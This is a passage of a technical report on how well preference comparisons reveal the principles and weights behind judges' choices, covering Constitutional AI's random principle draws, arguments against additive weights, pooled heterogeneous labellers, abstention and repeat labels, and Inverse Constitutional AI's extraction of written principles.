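Repeating a consideration in a list of principles gives it more weight. If half of the list amounts to "choose the less harmful response" in different words, that consideration has a weight of 50%. Bai and colleagues say that many of the 16 principles they wrote for an earlier stage of training, in which the assistant criticises and revises its own answers, are quite similar and address harm in general.

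The other is how decisive the feedback model is. The expected label for a comparison is the average of the probabilities the feedback model would give under each of the 16 principles. A principle that leads it to 95% moves this average 0.45/16, or about 2.8 percentage points, away from an even split, while one that leads it to 60% moves it about 0.6 points. A principle's influence on the labels is therefore its probability of being drawn multiplied by how strongly the feedback model responds to it.

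The draw also did not fully isolate the principle the feedback model was supposed to apply, because each request contained other principles. The request began with a few worked examples, each with its own randomly chosen principle.

In a variant of the method, the feedback model reasoned step by step before answering, which pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues got better results by restricting them to between 40% and 60%. Such limits can distort inferred weights. Suppose a feedback model draws accuracy 72% of the time and kindness 28%, and gives 95% to whichever response the drawn principle favours. As before, the average label is 95% for the favoured response when the principles agree, and 70% for the more accurate response when they conflict. A weighted sum fits these averages with weights of 1.90 for accuracy and 1.05 for kindness, a ratio of 1.8. If the researchers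 restrict the labels to between 40% and 60%, the averages become 60% and 54%, and the fitted weights become 0.29 and 0.11, a ratio of 2.6.

The draw probabilities are the same in both cases, so a researcher who fits a weighted sum to data from a random draw can't rely even on the ratio of the weights.

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) again describes drawing one principle at random for each comparison. It suggests that averaging over all the principles might produce better data, but leaves this for future work because it would take more computation. Averaging would remove the randomness that the draw adds to each label without changing the labels' long-run average. A researcher who sees only choices therefore can't tell whether a judge consults one random principle each time or averages the probabilities from all of them and chooses according to the result.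 Both methods produce the same choice frequencies for every comparison, including those where some principles don't apply.

### Kagan's case against fixed weights

Interactions raise a more basic doubt, which is whether a principle has a weight at all. Philosophers have argued about this in ethics, where they often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ in nothing else. The best-known example is James Rachels's 1975 argument about killing. One man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance. Another man intends to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning by accident, and watches him die. The second man seems no better than the first. The argument from there to a general conclusion has five steps:

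1. The two cases are alike except that one is a killing and the other a letting die.
2. The two acts seem equally wrong.
3. So the difference between killing and letting die has no effect in this pair.
4. The moral status of an act is the sum of the separate effects of its factors, and each factor has the same effect wherever it occurs.
5. So the difference between killing and letting die never matters in itself.

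In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) attacked the fourth step, which he called the Additive Assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports two of his objections. First, there are other matched pairs in which killing seems far worse than letting die. If the argument is valid for Rachels's pair, it is valid for those too, and together they prove that killing both is and is not worse than letting die. Second, the argument includes no justification for adding the factors rather than multiplying them or combining them in some other way. If factors multiply, a factor makes no difference whenever another factor is zero.

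In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill discusses such a conflict between Rachels's pair and a pair of his own in which killing seems worse. He infers that at least one of the two intuitions must be mistaken. On Kagan's view, both could be correct, because a factor's effect may differ from one pair to another.

The same thing can happen in preference data. Suppose a judge values kindness only in accurate answers. The judge picks the kinder of two accurate answers 80% of the time, and the kinder of two inaccurate answers 50% of the time. Both kinds of pair have the same votes, 0 for accuracy and +1 for kindness, so the researcher's table doesn't distinguish them. If the data contain equal numbers of each, the kinder answer wins 65% of the time and the fitted weight on kindness is 0.62. If 90% of the pairs are accurate, the kinder answer wins 77% of the time and the weight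 is 1.21. Neither weight describes the judge, and more data with the same mix would only make the estimate more precise.

No set of weights can represent some interactions. *A dilemma for reasons additivity* (Keeling, 2023) discusses an example by John Horty in which heat and rain each count against going for a run but count less in combination, because rain makes the heat easier to bear. In the version Keeling uses, one ought to run if it is both hot and raining, or neither, but not if it is only one of the two. Suppose heat has weight w₁ and rain has weight w₂, each factor is coded as +1 if present and −1 if absent, and one ought to run when the weighted sum is at least 0. Hot and dry weather then requires w₁ − w₂ < 0, and cool and rainy weather requires −w₁ + w₂ < 0. Adding the two gives 0 < 0, which is impossible.

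The best defense of additive weights is that such examples list the wrong factors. The runner ultimately cares about discomfort, which can have a fixed weight, and heat and rain matter only through their effect on it. Schwarz defends additivity on this basis in *Is value additive?*. He starts from things that people want for their own sake, such as being free from pain, and holds that the value of the whole is always the sum of the values of its features. Keeling agrees that additivists can explain away the runner example in this way.

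Keeling thinks a different problem is more serious. In his version of the model, if an act is right when at least one of two factors is present, the weights of the two factors must be equal. The sum is then exactly zero when one factor is present and the other is absent, so zero has to be enough for the act to be right. If an act is right only when both factors are present, zero must not be enough. The model therefore cannot handle both kinds of case with a single threshold. This problem matters less for weights inferred from comparisons, because a sum of zero there means that the judge is equally likely to pick either response.

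The reply about wrong factors also works for preference data, but it has a drawback. Perhaps the judge who likes kindness only in accurate answers values helping the user face the truth, which a kind falsehood does not do. A researcher could add this as a third principle, which favours responses that are both accurate and kind. Giving it a weight of 1.39 and kindness a weight of 0 reproduces the 80% and the 50% exactly.

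Counting a combination of qualities as a separate principle preserves additivity, but it changes the list of principles, and the original question was how much weight kindness has. It also makes additivity untestable if every combination can count as a principle, because a weighted sum can then reproduce any scores. For 23 qualities that a response either has or lacks, this would take more than 8 million weights. The regression by Sharma and colleagues had 23 weights and 15,000 pairs.

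That regression provides some practical support for simple addition. The neural network it was compared with could learn any interaction in the text, yet predicted the choices less than one percentage point better, so interactions may not matter much for prediction on that dataset. But the flat maximum shows that similar predictive accuracy is weak evidence that the weights are right.

### Principles about a whole pattern of decisions

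Redescribing the factors doesn't help with the principles that Flanigan and Si study. These principles evaluate a complete policy, which specifies a decision for every possible case. Egalitarianism, for example, requires that nobody receives too little in the long run.

Flanigan and Si's main example has two recipients, here called Ana and Ben, and two goods, here food parcels that are worth the same to either of them. Each parcel goes to one person, so there are four possible policies. The egalitarian score of a policy is 1 if each person gets a parcel and 0 if one person gets both. Flanigan and Si add a second principle, favouring one's family. If Ana is related to the judge and Ben is not, the family score is the share of parcels that Ana gets.

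| First parcel | Second parcel | Egalitarian score | Family score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana | 0 | 1 |
| Ana | Ben | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ben | Ana | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ben | Ben | 0 | 0 |

The judge is now asked who should get the first parcel. If Ben gets the second, choosing Ana over Ben raises the egalitarian score from 0 to 1. If Ana gets the second, choosing Ana over Ben lowers the score from 1 to 0. The question doesn't mention the second parcel, so egalitarianism favors Ana by 1 point in half of the possible situations and Ben by 1 point in the other half. The same is true when the question is about the second parcel.

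Flanigan and Si call a principle *perfectly inseparable* if, in every comparison, half of the possible policies for the remaining cases favour one option by some amount and the other half favour the other option by the same amount. The family principle is the opposite, because giving a parcel to Ana adds 0.5 to the family score whatever happens to the other parcel.

Their theorem states that a judge with perfectly inseparable principles makes the same choices as a judge without those principles, apart from a change in consistency. Suppose the first judge gives egalitarianism a weight of 0.9 and family a weight of 0.1, and has a b of 40. The egalitarian considerations cancel out, leaving log-odds of 40 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2 in favour of Ana. A second judge cares only about family, with a weight of 1 and a b of 4. This judge's log-odds are also 2 (4 × 1 × 0.5), so both judges give the parcel to Ana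 88% of the time. In the table of votes from the previous section, egalitarianism has a column of zeros, so its weight could be any number at least 0 and less than 1.

A system that learns from the first judge's answers under the standard assumptions will infer that only family matters and give Ana both parcels. By the judge's own nearly egalitarian weights, that policy scores 0.1, while giving each person one parcel scores 0.95 and the worst policy scores 0.

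The theorem assumes that the judge treats all the possible situations alike when reducing them to one verdict per principle, for instance by taking the average or the maximum. This is probably the most doubtful assumption about real people. A labeller who remembers giving the last parcel to Ana may consider that when deciding about the next, and then egalitarianism does affect the choice. The theorem also assumes that the judge evaluates each principle across all the situations before combining the principles, and that adding the inseparable principle does not change how the others trade off against each other, which is true of a weighted sum. Finally, the judge must always pick one of the two options.

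The argument also assumes that the researcher does not know b. If b were known to be 40 and the weights had to sum to 1, log-odds of 2 would imply a weight of 0.1 for family, leaving 0.9 for the other principles. If the researcher also knew that egalitarianism was the only other principle, its weight would have to be 0.9. In practice, nobody knows b for a human judge.

Exact cancellation is also a demanding requirement. Flanigan and Si prove that egalitarianism is inseparable in a broader class of problems with three or more recipients, but only in the weaker sense that its verdict on one decision depends on the others. They demonstrate perfect inseparability in small constructed examples. One of these concerns equal treatment and applies easily to language models. Suppose a labeller wants an assistant to write equally warm references for men and women. If asked to compare a warm and a restrained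 reference for one woman, the labeller can't use this principle to choose without knowing what the assistant would write for a comparable man.

When the cancellation is not exact, a principle of this kind influences the choices, but a standard model can misrepresent it. Suppose that, in the parcel example, the judge replaces both principles with proportionality, which sets a target share for each person. The targets are 60% of the parcels for Ana and 40% for Ben, and a policy's score is minus the squared distance from these targets. With two parcels, giving each person one is the best policy and scores −0.02. Giving Ana both scores −0.32, and giving Ben both scores −0.72.

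On the first parcel, choosing Ana gains 0.70 if the other parcel goes to Ben and loses 0.30 if it goes to Ana. A judge who averages the two has a net preference of 0.20 for Ana. The same holds for the second parcel, so the judge tends to choose Ana both times. A model that assumes each decision is independent fits these choices perfectly as a simple preference for Ana. Following it would give her both parcels, although the judge would have preferred an even split.

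Here the choices do contain information about proportionality, and the error comes from the model used to interpret them. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their principles first and then using those principles to interpret the comparisons, although they leave the formal development to future work. A researcher who knew that this judge cared about proportional shares could explain the preference for Ana. If the targets were 50% each, the preference would disappear, and comparisons about one parcel at a time would provide no information about how much the judge cared about proportionality.

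## Comparisons pooled from many judges

So far this report has assumed that one judge made all the choices in a file. Real preference datasets usually pool the choices of many people, and the researcher often can't tell which choices came from the same person. Fitting one set of weights to such a file always produces an answer, even if none of the contributors has those weights.

### Two camps or one balanced judge

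Suppose half of the judges give accuracy a weight of 3 and kindness a weight of 0, and the other half do the reverse. Each comparison goes to a judge picked at random, so the frequencies in the data are averages over the two groups. When one answer is more accurate and the other is kinder, the first group picks the more accurate answer 95% of the time and the second picks it 5% of the time, for an average of 50%. When the answers differ only in accuracy, the first group picks the more accurate one 95% of the time and the second picks it 50% of the time, for an average of 73%. When one answer is both more accurate and kinder, both groups pick it 95% of the time.

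A single judge who gives each principle a weight of 0.98 also splits 50-50 on conflicts and follows a lone vote 73% of the time. The two explanations differ only on easy comparisons, where both principles agree and this judge picks the better answer 88% of the time instead of 95%. About 70 easy comparisons would separate the explanations by two standard errors, but a file without any could not separate them, however large it was.

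| Who makes the choices | Principles conflict | Only one votes | Both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps, (3, 0) and (0, 3) | 50% | 73% | 95% |
| One judge with weights (0.98, 0.98) | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| One judge who draws a principle at random | 50% | 73% | 95% |

The last row is the random-draw judge from the previous section, with equal chances of drawing accuracy and kindness and the same 5% error rate. This judge matches the two camps on every pattern of votes. Picking a random person who follows one principle has the same effect as asking one person who picks a principle at random, so no number of anonymous comparisons can distinguish a population split into two camps from one in which everyone picks a principle at random.

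Even a researcher who knows the judges form two single-minded camps can't work out the average weights across all the judges. Suppose 46% of the judges care only about accuracy, with a weight of 4.8, and 54% care only about kindness, with a weight of 2.4. The accuracy camp is smaller but more consistent, and these two effects cancel exactly, so all the frequencies in the table's first row stay the same. But the average weights are now 2.2 for accuracy and 1.3 for kindness, while both were 1.5 in the original population.

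*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives the general result that nobody can learn the average of people's scores for a response from anonymous preferences when those preferences differ. It also finds that in such cases direct preference optimization, a popular training method, ranks responses in line with the Borda count rather than that average. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

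### What the pooled file does determine

Pooled comparisons determine the share of choices that went to each response, for each prompt and each pair of responses that people compared. Pukdee and colleagues call these shares together the conditional preference distribution, and treat it as what comparison data encode, however the choices came about. The distribution describes the judges as a group, and it is the same for the two camps as for the judge who draws at random.

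When no single set of scores or weights can reproduce these shares, fitting returns the set that comes closest. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this measure of closeness counts each pair in proportion to how often it occurs in the data. The fitted scores or weights therefore depend on how often each pair was compared, as well as on the people who judged them.

For the two camps, the best-fitting weighted sum depends on the mix of comparisons in the file. If the file has no comparisons in which the principles agree, each principle gets a weight of 0.98. If it has equal numbers of comparisons in which the principles agree, they conflict, only accuracy favors a response, and only kindness does, each weight is 1.18. If the principles agree in 90% of comparisons and only one favors a response in the rest, each weight is about 1.45. The judges are the same in all three files, and none of them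 weights the two principles equally.

### Three explanations of an even split

A 50-50 split on a single question is ambiguous even without any theory of principles and weights. Saravanan and colleagues distinguish three possible causes. The judges might all be unsure and answer at random. Half might firmly prefer one response and half the other. Or none of them might have a preference, and they pick a response only because the form requires one.

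To make this exact, they describe each judge by a number, here called the judge's *lean*. It is the probability that the judge prefers the first response minus the probability that the judge prefers the second. A lean of 1 means always the first, −1 means always the second, and 0 means no tendency either way. Three quantities then summarise the population's answers to a question:

- μ is the average lean.
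- τ is the variance of the lean between judges, which measures lasting disagreement.
- α is the share of responses that would be a tie, a refusal or an abstention if the form allowed it.

If judges without a preference flip a fair coin, the first response wins with probability (1 + μ)/2. Neither τ nor α appears in this formula, so anonymous forced choices fix μ and nothing else. The other two quantities can take any values that satisfy

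α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

For example, suppose 70% of choices go to the first response, so that μ is 0.4. Every judge might pick it with a probability of 70%, in which case τ and α are both 0. Or 70% of judges might always prefer the first response and 30% always the second, which makes τ 0.84. Or 40% of judges might always prefer the first response while the other 60% have no preference, which makes α 0.6 and τ 0.24. A developer might want to average out the noise in the first case, offer different groups different systems in the second, and ask a better question in the third.

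Saravanan and colleagues assume that undecided judges choose as if by a fair coin flip because this assumption is the most favorable to forced choice. If undecided judges instead tend to click on the longer response, μ becomes a mix of real preference and habit.

### Asking the same judge twice

Repeated labels can reveal lasting disagreement, because people with firm opposing views contradict each other but not themselves. A judge with lean m picks the first response with probability (1 + m)/2 and the second with probability (1 − m)/2. If the judge answers the same question twice, independently, the two answers differ with probability

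2 × (1 + m)/2 × (1 − m)/2 = (1 − m²)/2.

Averaged over all judges, this is (1 − the mean of m²)/2. Two answers from different judges, picked at random, differ with probability (1 − μ²)/2. Subtracting one from the other leaves

(the mean of m² − μ²)/2 = τ/2,

because the variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. So the gap between how often judges disagree with each other and how often they disagree with themselves is half of the lasting disagreement.

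In the example with two camps, two random judges disagree on 50% of conflicts, while a single judge asked the same question twice gives different answers only 9% of the time. The gap is 41 points and τ is 0.82. If everyone balances the two principles equally, or picks one at random each time, judges disagree with themselves as often as with each other and the gap is zero. Repeated questions can therefore show whether the population is split into camps or each judge is split between the principles, which anonymous comparisons could not do.

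The calculation depends on the two answers being independent, but people remember what they said. Suppose all the judges are guessing, but half of the time they recall their first answer and repeat it. They would contradict themselves only 25% of the time, and the formula would give τ as 0.5 when the true value is 0. Spacing the two questions far apart should help. Lasting disagreement is also not always about values, since two people may consistently read the instructions differently.

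### Allowing judges to abstain

Repeats still can't distinguish guessing from having no preference. In both cases, every judge's lean is zero and the second answer is a coin flip. A "neither" button separates the two cases if people use it whenever it applies, because the share of judges who press it is α. The remaining answers also give μ, which is the share for the first response minus the share for the second. They don't give τ, so a researcher who wants all three quantities needs both repeats and abstentions.

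| Source of a 50-50 split | Two judges disagree | One judge disagrees with self | Judges who abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone guesses | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The first two columns of figures come from forced choices, and the last from a form that allows abstention.

Collecting enough of this data for every question would be expensive. Saravanan and colleagues give sample sizes that guarantee a correct diagnosis when τ and α are not too close to the thresholds a developer uses to decide what to do. For a 95% chance of success on one question with a margin of 0.1, their formulas require about 61,000 ordinary choices, 15,000 repeated pairs and 1,000 answers with abstention allowed. These sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary, and far smaller samples can work if the differences are large.

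Saravanan and colleagues ran their own test with three types of question, for which the right response was to average out noise, to personalise, or to ask again. They matched the forced-choice frequencies across the three types. With only 512 ordinary choices per question, a decision rule did little better than chance. Adding up to 64 repeated pairs per question let it pick out the lasting splits, and adding up to 64 answers with abstention allowed let it pick out the missing preferences. Only both additions together let it reliably identify all three types. The data were synthetic and followed the constructions in the proofs, so the test confirms that the mathematics works at modest sample sizes but provides no evidence about how real labellers behave when they see a question twice or are allowed to skip it.

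### Choosing among three responses

Asking a judge twice requires keeping track of people, which not every project does. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) considered whether one answer from each person could be enough. In their model, each judge has their own weights on known features of the responses, and the researcher wants to know how those weights are distributed in the population.

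Pooled two-way choices are provably not enough to determine the judges' weights. If half of the judges have some set of weights and the other half have the same weights with the signs reversed, then whenever the first half picks a response with probability p, the second half picks it with probability 1 − p. The average is always 50%, whatever the weights are. A population with strong opposing views, one with weaker opposing views, and one that is indifferent to everything therefore all produce the same data, however many people take part.

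The proof requires half of the population to dislike accuracy as much as the other half likes it, which is unrealistic. Assuming that no weight is negative would rule out the mirror-image example. The example with camps of 46% and 54% would still hold, because all of its weights are zero or positive and the comparisons record only votes.

Chidambaram and colleagues show that the problem goes away if each person picks a favourite from three responses. In the mirror-image population, suppose half of the judges score responses X, Y and Z at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them at −2, 0 and 2. In the usual extension of the logistic model to several options, a judge picks each response with a probability proportional to e raised to its score. The first half therefore picks X 87% of the time, Y 12% and Z 2%, and the second half does the reverse. Across the whole population, X and Z get 44%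 each and Y gets 12%, whereas an indifferent population would give each of them 33%. Both populations split 50-50 on every pair, but the mirror-image population rarely picks Y, the compromise, from all three because neither half scores it highest.

Under the general theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from 2012 work by Fox and colleagues, one such choice per person determines the whole distribution of weights. The theorem assumes unlimited people, sufficiently varied options, logistic errors and some mild technical conditions. As with repeats, this result gives little indication of how much data is needed. Suppose the two populations with average weights of (1.5, 1.5) and (2.2, 1.3) each choose among an accurate response, a kind one and one that is neither. The accurate and kind responses get 48% each in the first population, and 49% and 46% in the second. Separating these results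 by two standard errors would take about 4,000 choices.

Chidambaram and colleagues also suggest that two-way choices fail whenever each person answers only a finite number of questions. Their mirror-image example doesn't establish this, because a second answer from each judge would show that people with strong views answer consistently. Their own training method relies on several answers per person. It estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each of several types, trains one language model per type with the answers weighted by those probabilities, and repeats the two steps.

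*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. It assumes that people's scores for a list of items follow a joint normal distribution, and it aims to learn the correlations, such as whether people who like one response also tend to like another. The paper proves that for any such distribution over three or more items, infinitely many others give the same choice frequencies for every pair. For example, if all the items have the same average score, every pair splits 50-50 whatever the correlations are. Choices of the best of three items do determine the distribution, apart from its arbitrary level and scale.

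This model has no principles or features that carry over from one item to the next, so it needs much more data as the number of items grows. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that any accurate method needs every pair of items to appear together in enough of the questions. A set of 1,000 responses has almost 500,000 pairs. Covering every pair may be feasible for a fixed menu of products, but not for everything a language model might write.

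### Why larger menus are not always enough

Both results assume a particular form for people's preferences. Economists study a more general *random preference model*, in which each person has some ranking of the options and the researcher wants to know how common each ranking is. Lin notes in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) that the answer is generally not unique, as Peter Fishburn showed in 1998.

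A standard example uses four responses: A is accurate and well written, B is kind and well written, C is accurate and badly written, and D is kind and badly written. In one population, half of the people rank them A-B-C-D and always prefer the accurate response to a kind one of equal writing quality, while the other half rank them B-A-D-C and always prefer the kind one. In another population, half rank them A-B-D-C and half B-A-C-D, so everyone prefers accuracy in one of the pairs A and B or C and D, and kindness in the other. Each response's share of choices is the same in both populations, whichever two, three or four responses the researcher offers.

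A weighted sum would rule out the second population, since preferring A to B requires accuracy to have more weight than kindness and preferring D to C requires the opposite. So the success of three-way choices depends partly on the assumption that the same weights apply everywhere, which is false if the principles interact. Without that assumption, the researcher could still ask each person about both pairs and check whether the answers are correlated.

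An analyst can also report a range for how common each ranking could be. Sher, Fox and colleagues calculate such ranges in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings over Discrete Choices* using linear programming, which finds the largest and smallest values that a set of constraints allows. In the example with four options, the share of people who rank them A-B-C-D could be anything from 0 to one half. The researchers find that assuming everyone prefers more of each good characteristic doesn't generally narrow such ranges to a single value.

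### When unlabelled answers are enough

Two-way choices can sometimes reveal the full distribution of preferences if the options vary finely enough. Lin gives a short proof of a 2006 theorem by Gul and Pesendorfer about choices between lotteries. Suppose everyone ranks the excellent, mediocre and useless drafts from the earlier example in that order, with the value of the excellent draft set to 1 and that of the useless one to 0. Each person values the mediocre draft at some u between 0 and 1, and the researcher wants to know how u varies from person to person.

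The researcher offers people a choice between a mediocre draft for certain and a gamble that yields the excellent draft with probability t and the useless one otherwise. Someone who maximises expected value takes the sure thing if u is greater than t, so the share of people who take it is the share whose u exceeds t. If 80% take it when t is 0.3 and 25% take it when t is 0.6, then 55% of people have a u between 0.3 and 0.6. Varying t from 0 to 1 gives the whole distribution of u. With more prizes, the same method gives the distribution of every weighted combination of the prizes' values, which is enough to fix their joint distribution.

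A similar method would work for weights if people made no errors. The researcher would offer people one extra unit of accuracy in exchange for t units of kindness, and the share who accept would be the share whose weight on accuracy is more than t times their weight on kindness. Votes don't record these amounts, so they lose the information about t.

The theorem depends on its assumptions about how people evaluate gambles. Lin shows that it still holds if people are also disappointed when a gamble turns out worse than its overall value. But it fails for weighted expected utility, a model in which some prizes count for more or less than their probabilities warrant. Under that model, the distribution is unique with three prizes but not with four or more.

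Numerical answers carry more information than choices, and may even let a researcher separate two people who answer anonymously. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two drivers who want an electric car. The researcher describes a car with a range of 200 km that costs €30,000, and asks both drivers what price would make a car with a range of 400 km equally attractive. The answers are €34,000 and €43,000, but the researcher doesn't know which driver gave which.

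Each new question brings two more unlabelled answers. After ten questions, there are 512 ways of dividing the answers between the two drivers. Auriau and colleagues show how to choose questions that avoid this growth. They split each scale, such as price or range, into segments within which every extra unit is worth the same to a given driver. One or two questions within a single pair of segments give the two drivers' exchange rates between price and range, but don't show which rates from different segments belong to the same driver. Questions that cross into a neighbouring segment combine a rate from each segment, and the answers show which rates belong to the same driver. The procedure recovers both drivers' values after a finite number of questions.

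It needs exactly two people who both answer every question without error, and the researcher must know in advance where the segments begin and end. A pooled preference dataset meets none of these conditions. The number of camps is also usually unknown, although Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, offers a partial solution. She assumes that the choices came from a few preferences, followed imperfectly, and looks for an explanation that keeps both the number of preferences and the number of unexplained choices low. She proves that this can recover the exact number of preferences, but the result depends on the assumption that there are only a few.

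### Letting people say they are torn

Someone may abstain from a comparison because they see no reason to choose either response, or because they see strong reasons to choose each. Flanigan and Si call the first *indifference* and the second *conflict*. Their examples come from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit one of two groups. Choosing between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag produces indifference, while choosing between saving one's mother and 1,000 strangers produces conflict.

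In the bakery comparison, a judge who weights both principles at 3 and a judge who weights both at 0.1 each pick the blunt answer 50% of the time. If they could explain their choices, the first would say "I'm torn" and the second would say "I don't mind". These reports would distinguish the judges without further comparisons.

Flanigan and Si tested the idea on simulated people. Each person has several priorities, and each priority favours more of a single known feature. The learner uses *Bayesian active learning*. It tracks the weightings that are still plausible and chooses the next question by how much their predicted answers to it differ.

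In the first set of simulations, the simulated people had to pick an option even when they were torn or indifferent. They chose in ways the learner's model did not account for, such as following a strict priority order, leaning towards one side or choosing at random. Accuracy fell sharply on some measures and only modestly on others.

Flanigan and Si then let the simulated people report conflict and indifference, and extended the learner to use these reports. The learner needed considerably fewer questions to learn their preferences accurately. A single "can't decide" button covering both conflict and indifference also sped up learning substantially. A plausible reason is that an undecided answer means the person is near the point where one option overtakes the other, whereas a forced choice shows only which side of that point the answer fell on.

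The size of the benefit with real labellers is uncertain. Flanigan and Si offer evidence that people can plausibly give such reports, but they measured the benefit on simulated people whose indecision follows a formal model. A tired labeller might press "can't decide" to get to the next question, and a learner that treated this as a conflict between strong priorities would draw the wrong conclusion about the weights.

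## Turning comparisons into written principles

In the examples so far, the researcher knew the principles and lacked only the weights or the combination rule. In practice, a language model often reads the comparisons and writes down principles that could explain them. This leaves another choice open, because the writer can merge two principles, split one into several or rename one, and each change can alter the weights.

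### The same judge in two vocabularies

Suppose a judge follows the additive model with a weight of 3 on accuracy and 1 on detail, and b is 1. Another researcher describes this judge with two different principles. One, here called substance, is the half-sum of the votes on accuracy and detail. The other, economy, is their half-difference, so it favours a short accurate answer over a long inaccurate one. If a is the vote of accuracy and d the vote of detail, then

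4 × (a + d)/2 + 2 × (a − d)/2 = 3a + d.

Weights of 4 on substance and 2 on economy therefore describe the same judge as weights of 3 on accuracy and 1 on detail.

| Votes of accuracy, detail | Log-odds from 3 and 1 | Votes of substance, economy | Log-odds from 4 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 4 | 1, 0 | 4 |
| 1, −1 | 2 | 0, 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 3 | ½, ½ | 3 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | ½, −½ | 1 |

Both tables of votes pass the rank test, so unlimited data would fix the weights in either vocabulary. But no comparison could show which vocabulary is right, because the two descriptions give the same result for every possible pair. In the earlier example, the rival weightings of accuracy, detail and kindness gave different results for a pair that was missing from the file, so adding that pair could have distinguished them.

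The weights can still mislead a reader. The judge picks the more detailed of two equally accurate answers 73% of the time, but someone who sees a weight of 2 on economy might conclude that the judge dislikes detail.

Many other vocabularies would work as well. If the researcher mixes the columns of votes in any proportions that allow the original votes to be recovered, some set of weights on the mixed columns will reproduce the judge exactly.

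Splitting a principle has a similar effect. Suppose the researcher replaces accuracy with "correct facts" and "correct sums", and no comparison involves both. Each gets a weight of 3. Accuracy had 75% of the total weight before the split, and its two parts together have 86%.

Ordinary language limits this freedom, since few people think in half-differences. But words such as "helpful", "clear" and "professional" also mix accuracy, detail and tone in unspecified proportions. A researcher can choose the vocabulary in advance, as Sharma and colleagues did with their 23 features, but the weights then describe the judge in the researcher's terms.

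### How Inverse Constitutional AI writes a list

Findeis and colleagues let a language model supply the vocabulary, and treat the task as one of compression. They look for the list c, with at most n principles, that maximises

agreement(p_o, p_M(c)).

Here p_o stands for the original choices, and p_M(c) for the choices a language model M makes on the same pairs with the list c in its prompt. Their agreement, called *reconstruction accuracy*, is the share of choices that match. M is the *executor*, which is whatever turns a constitution or its votes into a final choice.

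The formula contains no weights and no combination rule. A list scores well if it leads M to the recorded choices, whatever the reason, and two very different lists can tie. The algorithm searches for a good list in five steps, and each step could turn out differently in another run.

1. A language model reads one comparison, is told which response won, and suggests rules of ten words or fewer that might explain the choice. By default it does this with two prompts, one of which claims that the annotator was looking for bad responses, so that rules about bad qualities also come up. The suggestions depend on the prompts and on the randomness in the model's output.
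2. An embedding model converts each rule into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a procedure called k-means sorts the rules into k groups with similar numbers. The researcher chooses k, and k-means usually starts from random positions.
3. The software picks one rule at random from each group and discards the others. If "gives correct figures" and "gives more figures" end up in the same group, chance determines which of them goes forward.
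4. A language model reads each comparison along with several of the remaining rules, and answers "A", "B" or "None" for each rule. This is the *annotator model*, which decides how a written principle votes. Its answers may vary between runs, and possibly with the other rules in the same request.
5. The software drops rules that do not help or that vote on fewer than 10% of comparisons. It ranks the rest by their number of correct votes minus their number of incorrect ones, and keeps the top n, usually five. In a small file, a few changed votes can alter which rules make the cut.

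The last step can rank a principle above one with a larger weight. Suppose "prefer the longer response" votes on 800 of 1,000 comparisons and matches the judge's choice in 60% of them. It has 480 correct votes and 320 incorrect ones, for a score of 160. "Avoid insulting the user" votes on 120 other comparisons and matches the judge's choice in 95% of them. It has 114 correct votes and 6 incorrect ones, for a score of 108. The length rule ranks higher because it applies more often. If no other principle affects these comparisons, the length rule's weight in the additive model is 0.4, compared with 2.9 for the insult rule.

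The score also treats each principle separately. If accuracy and detail always favor the same response, they get the same score, even if the judge cares about only one of them. Findeis and colleagues mention fitting a regression to weight the principles as a promising extension.

Repeating a principle may partly make up for the lack of weights. When Findeis and colleagues left out the steps that remove duplicates, average agreement rose from 66% to 70% on one test set and fell from 87% to 80% on another. These changes are small compared with the variation between runs, but the researchers suggest that repeating a principle could help when the executor tends not to follow it. The duplicate would then add weight to the principle, as it does when a feedback model draws its principles at random.

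### Tests with planted principles

To check the method against a known answer, Findeis and colleagues built three synthetic datasets of 30 pairs each, with ten pairs for each of three rules. The first uses rules on which people and models have no strong shared view: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. In the second, the preferred answers are truthful, helpful and polite. The third reverses the choices in the second. They ran the method six times on each dataset, using GPT-3.5-Turbo, and compared its agreement with the datasets' choices to that of a model that picks the better response without a list.

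The table below gives these results and those on real comparisons from AlpacaEval, a dataset for evaluating models, where GPT-4o was the executor. The last column shows the results of reversing the verdicts that the model gave without a list.

| Choices to reproduce | With extracted list | Without a list | Without a list, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, colours and ice cream | 87% | 38% | 62% |
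| Truthful, helpful and polite | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| The same, with choices reversed | 84% | 0% | 100% |
| AlpacaEval, 65 test pairs | 68% | 73% | 28% |
| AlpacaEval with choices reversed, 65 test pairs | 66% | 27% | 72% |
| AlpacaEval with choices reversed, 324 test pairs | 61% | 34% | about 66% |

The synthetic scores come from the same 30 pairs the method used to write the lists, so they do not show how well the lists work on new pairs. But the lists clearly contain information about the planted rules. When Findeis and colleagues skipped the testing and filtering steps and picked candidates at random, agreement on the cats, colours and ice cream fell from 87% to 52%.

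This experiment cannot test weights. Each pair about cats, colours or ice cream involves only one of the rules, and the choices contain no errors. Any three positive weights therefore reproduce all 30 choices. A method could score 100% here even though the choices don't show whether the judge would give up lemon ice cream to get a story about a cat.

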